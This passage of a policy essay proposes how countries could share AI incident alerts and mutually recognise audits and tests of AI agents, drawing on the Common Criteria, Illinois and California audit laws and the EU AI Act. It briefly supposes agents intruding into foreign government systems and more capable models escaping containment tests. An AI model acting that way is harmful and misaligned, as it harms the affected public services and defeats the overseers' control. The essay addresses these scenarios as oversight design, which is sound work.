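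Allies can act before Congress does. Australia could make prompt notification a condition of selling AI services to its government, and the EU can already question developers that sell there. OpenAI is helping Australia develop reporting protocols, according to The Straits Times. Companies with foreign customers and staff have good reasons to comply. A small American operator with neither could ignore an Australian rule, so Australia would still need the US government's help with such firms.

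### Membership by job

Whether the framework should stop at allies depends on the function. Any country that can answer calls, alone or through a shared regional desk, should be able to join the contact list. The definitions should be open to any country willing to use them and submit figures, and the OECD should invite non-members to help revise them. A wide directory of trusted issuers does little harm as long as each country chooses which entries to accept.

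Sharing of confidential reports should begin with the Five Eyes. Japan, the EU countries and Singapore would be obvious candidates to join next. Before admitting a country, members could check whether its laws protect another government's reports from disclosure and then run an exercise with it. These tests would be fairer than requiring membership in a particular alliance. A member that leaked a report could lose access to confidential reports but stay on the contact list.

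If an agent gets into a country's systems, that country should have a right to an initial alert from the agent's operator or the operator's government, even if the country belongs to none of these networks. Officials might reasonably withhold technical details from a hostile government, but keeping the intrusion secret would leave the victim's hospitals or tax offices exposed. It would also give that government little reason to send a warning when one of its own companies' agents broke into an allied server.

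## How could countries with different laws accept each other's checks?

To accept the logistics firm's agent without inspecting the firm, country C's customs service has to rely on checks that someone in country B carried out under B's laws. Those laws will probably differ from C's. The European Union regulates AI developers by statute, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary practices. Biometric Update reports that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, in a November paper, found preventive rules for powerful models forming in the United States, the EU and Saudi Arabia, but with different scope, legal force and enforcement.

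Countries are therefore unlikely to adopt identical laws, but they can accept the same test result and attach different consequences to it, as long as they agree on what the tester measured.

### From shared advice to a treaty

Shared guidance, like the joint text of May 2026, requires the least commitment from governments, which can publish it without changing any law. But nobody inspects the firms that claim to follow it, so it gives customs officials no evidence about this firm.

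Governments could go further by writing the same technical profile into their purchasing contracts. Any buyer can set conditions, so this works whether or not a country has an AI statute. Country C could require the customs software it buys to refuse revoked tokens, and country B's ministries could require the operators they hire to use credentials that follow the profile. Each government would still do its own checks, so a firm selling to five of them might have to take the same test five times. The requirements also would not apply to operators that sell nothing to governments.

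Mutual recognition means countries don't have to repeat each other's tests. Country C would accept a report from a laboratory that country B had approved, then apply its own law to the results. A failed test might lead to a fine in C and only a lost contract in B. The United States and Canada have worked this way since 1995, when they set up a joint programme to validate components that encrypt data.

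A treaty is the strongest commitment. It could oblige countries to create powers they lack, such as the power to order a halt, and it would be harder for a new government to abandon. However, parliaments usually have to ratify treaties, and Singapore's proposed UN convention would still leave recognition unsettled. Recognising a few test results is a better first goal. The purchasing profile would help, because laboratories need a common test before anyone can recognise their results.

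### What would somebody have to check?

Country C needs to know four things before it relies on an agent system from abroad. Software can test some of them, but a person has to check the others by asking difficult questions.

| What country C needs to know | What software can test | What needs an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer vets operators | Whether signatures are valid and revocation lists arrive on time | Whether staff really check each company |
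| The service honours limits and revocation | Almost everything, by sending forbidden requests and revoked tokens | Whether the test account behaves like a real one |
| The logs are complete | Whether anybody altered or removed an entry | Whether the system recorded every action in the first place |
| The agent passed a containment test | The time from alert to halt in a scripted drill | Whether the drill resembles the agent's real work |

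The revocation test is the easiest to share. Officials in country B could run it every night on country C's customs server if they had permission and a test account, and C's own engineers should get the same result. Vetting is harder to test from outside. An auditor could read the issuer's files, but a better test would be to apply for a credential in the name of a company that doesn't exist.

Logs need both methods. In a common design, each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting or changing an entry later breaks the chain. But the chain cannot reveal an action that the system never recorded. In the customs example, an auditor could pick a day at random and compare the logistics firm's log with the one at customs. A declaration that appears only in the customs log would show that the firm's log is incomplete. This comparison works only if the other side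 also keeps good records, and Services Australia did not notice the break-in at its own portal.

### The Common Criteria precedent

Governments have already solved a version of this problem for security products such as firewalls and smart cards, using an international evaluation standard called the Common Criteria. A vendor pays a laboratory to examine its product. A national body approves the laboratory, reviews its work and issues the certificate.

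Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, some members issue certificates and accept each other's, while others only accept them. Without the arrangement, a vendor could face a separate evaluation in each member country. Before a scheme can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch how it handles a real evaluation. Qatar became the 18th issuing scheme in March 2023, a month after Poland became the 17th, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Membership that only involves accepting certificates would suit a small customs service that has no laboratory but wants to rely on someone else's.

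The members limit what they recognise. The standard has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure it is. The arrangement of May 2000 covered certificates up to EAL4. Its replacement, ratified in September 2014, lowered the general limit to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency. The main exception is for certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a jointly written set of requirements for one type of product. A country may still demand a deeper evaluation at home, but the others need not accept the result.

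The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* explains why members lowered the ceiling to improve security. They wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without badly affecting their price or availability, and they wanted comparable, reproducible results. At higher levels, a laboratory relies more on its own judgement of design documents and source code, so two laboratories can examine the same firewall and reach different conclusions. A shared profile makes such disagreements less likely. Governments also prefer to keep their most sensitive evaluations to themselves.

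An agent framework could limit recognition by the same principle, so that countries accept a result only if two competent laboratories would probably both reach it. The tests of limits and revocation would qualify first, followed by measurements of how long it takes to halt an agent in a drill. A general finding that an agent is safe would not qualify, because there is no agreed way to reproduce it.

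### Certifying something that keeps changing

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in a stated configuration. If the vendor makes a minor change, the scheme can review the change and extend the certificate to the new version, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Certificates normally last five years. The logistics firm's agent, by contrast, got a new model, new instructions and a payment tool in one week.

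Fusco argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the operator will deploy it and be revisited after an update or a safeguard failure. Reassessing the whole system after every change would keep laboratories testing constantly. Certifying the parts separately and repeating only the tests whose results the change could affect would take less work.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | The containment test, because a more capable model may find a way out that the old one missed |
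| New tool or wider permissions | The containment test and the test of limits |
| Reworded instructions | The automatic tests only |
| More copies running | The halt drill, if the number exceeds what the last drill covered |
| A reportable incident | Every test of the control that failed |

None of these changes affects whether the customs server honours a revocation, so the revocation result would stay valid until customs changed its own software. Results also need an expiry date, in case a change goes unreported. An automatic result might last a week and an auditor's finding might last a year, though these figures are guesses.

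Besides incurring a laboratory fee, re-testing can undermine the certificate's purpose, because an operator that would lose its certificate by installing a security fix has a reason to delay the fix. The operator should be able to install urgent fixes at once and keep the certificate for, say, 30 days while it arranges the remaining tests, provided that the automatic tests still pass.

### Could one audit serve several governments?

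Four arrangements for independent checking have taken shape, three of them in the United States.

| Arrangement | Who or what it covers | Who does the checking | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Large developers' safety frameworks | An auditor hired by the developer, every year | Mandatory, with fines |
| California, from 2029 or earlier | The auditors themselves | A state agency keeps the register | Registration is mandatory for auditors, but developers need not have an audit |
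| White House accord | Six companies' controls and monitoring | An outside auditor or evaluator that works with the company | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | Mandatory |

Illinois has the most precise rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor. The law firm Cooley sees a wider shift from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to prove that it works. Its *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points to a similar audit duty in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

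The text published by the Illinois General Assembly applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

California regulates the auditors instead. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the AI controls that state law requires, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and have written procedures that refer to standards such as ISO's and NIST's. A second, voluntary tier gives some organisations a government credential. Audits are optional, but having one may reduce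 a company's legal liability. An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

The White House accord, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether their controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both keep the promise and still produce reports that can't be compared.

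Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized" and, together, a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the laws impose similar duties to publish and report but differ on checks.

An Illinois audit currently could not formally replace another government's check. Illinois accepts a substitute for its own audit only under a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated and that requires equivalent independent audits. The accord is voluntary and the federal practices of October only recommend outside auditors, so neither seems to qualify. The Act does not provide for audits under another state's or country's law.

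The evidence behind an audit is easier to reuse. The AI Office could ask a developer for its Illinois report and treat the auditor's tests as a starting point. It would probably need the unredacted copy, because the public version may omit trade secrets and anything that affects US national security, and those passages might matter most to a foreign government. The developer must keep the unredacted copy until five years after it withdraws the model. The AI Office may itself appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and nothing obvious prevents it from choosing a firm that also audits for Illinois.

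Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of an approved European one. But these bodies check only some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, and not general-purpose models.

A common profile could also enter the Illinois system without a change in the law. Developers there must explain how their safety frameworks incorporate international standards, and must then follow those frameworks. If a developer adopted an allied containment test, its auditor would presumably have to check whether the developer had followed it. Unfortunately for country C, none of the four arrangements appears to test whether an issuer vets operators or whether a service honours revocation. The US arrangements also do not cover a logistics firm that only rents a model.

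### Weak checkers, paperwork and paid evaluators

If every member accepts every certificate, a careless operator will look for the most lenient laboratory. Common Criteria members address this by monitoring one another's evaluations and limiting mutual acceptance to lower levels of assurance. Their admission of an 18th scheme suggests that they still trust the arrangement, though it is weak evidence that all 18 are equally strict. Under an agent framework, countries could check strictness more directly by repeating a random sample of each other's automatic tests and publishing how often the results disagreed. If repeat tests kept contradicting one type of result from a laboratory, other countries could stop accepting that type from it while still accepting the rest.

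The worry that certificates reward paperwork has better evidence. A Common Criteria profile for certificate authorities attributes past breaches to poor security controls and says third-party audits were not enough to identify the lapses. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits before it collapsed in 2011.

Browser makers later added a check that did not depend on auditors by requiring issuers to enter new certificates in public logs that anyone can search. In 2015 Google used such a log to find that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Issuers of agent credentials could keep a similar log of the operators they vouch for. The logistics firm could then spot a credential that somebody else had obtained in its name, although the log would also reveal which companies use agents.

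Illinois legislators argued about who was qualified to carry out audits under the state's bill on powerful AI models. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that state senator John Curran told a committee that an early version would have let his next-door neighbour do it. Amendments then set out who could be an auditor, but the industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would be making highly subjective decisions without national standards or certifications. That is a fair criticism of the audit as it stands and a good reason for a shared profile that specifies the tests.

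The hardest problem is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. California also bars auditors from judging their own earlier work, and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. Fusco would require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but under the Illinois law the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

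An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Judgements about an AI company's internal controls may also have no right answer to check them against, unlike smokestack readings.

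Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of what it costs to administer its Act. A similar fee could pay auditors assigned by a public body. This would require more qualified auditors than the few research groups that now do most of the work. Recognition between countries could help by letting a British or Japanese laboratory take a turn auditing an American developer with which it has no other business. The laboratory would still need access to the model, which the US government has sometimes refused to foreign testers.
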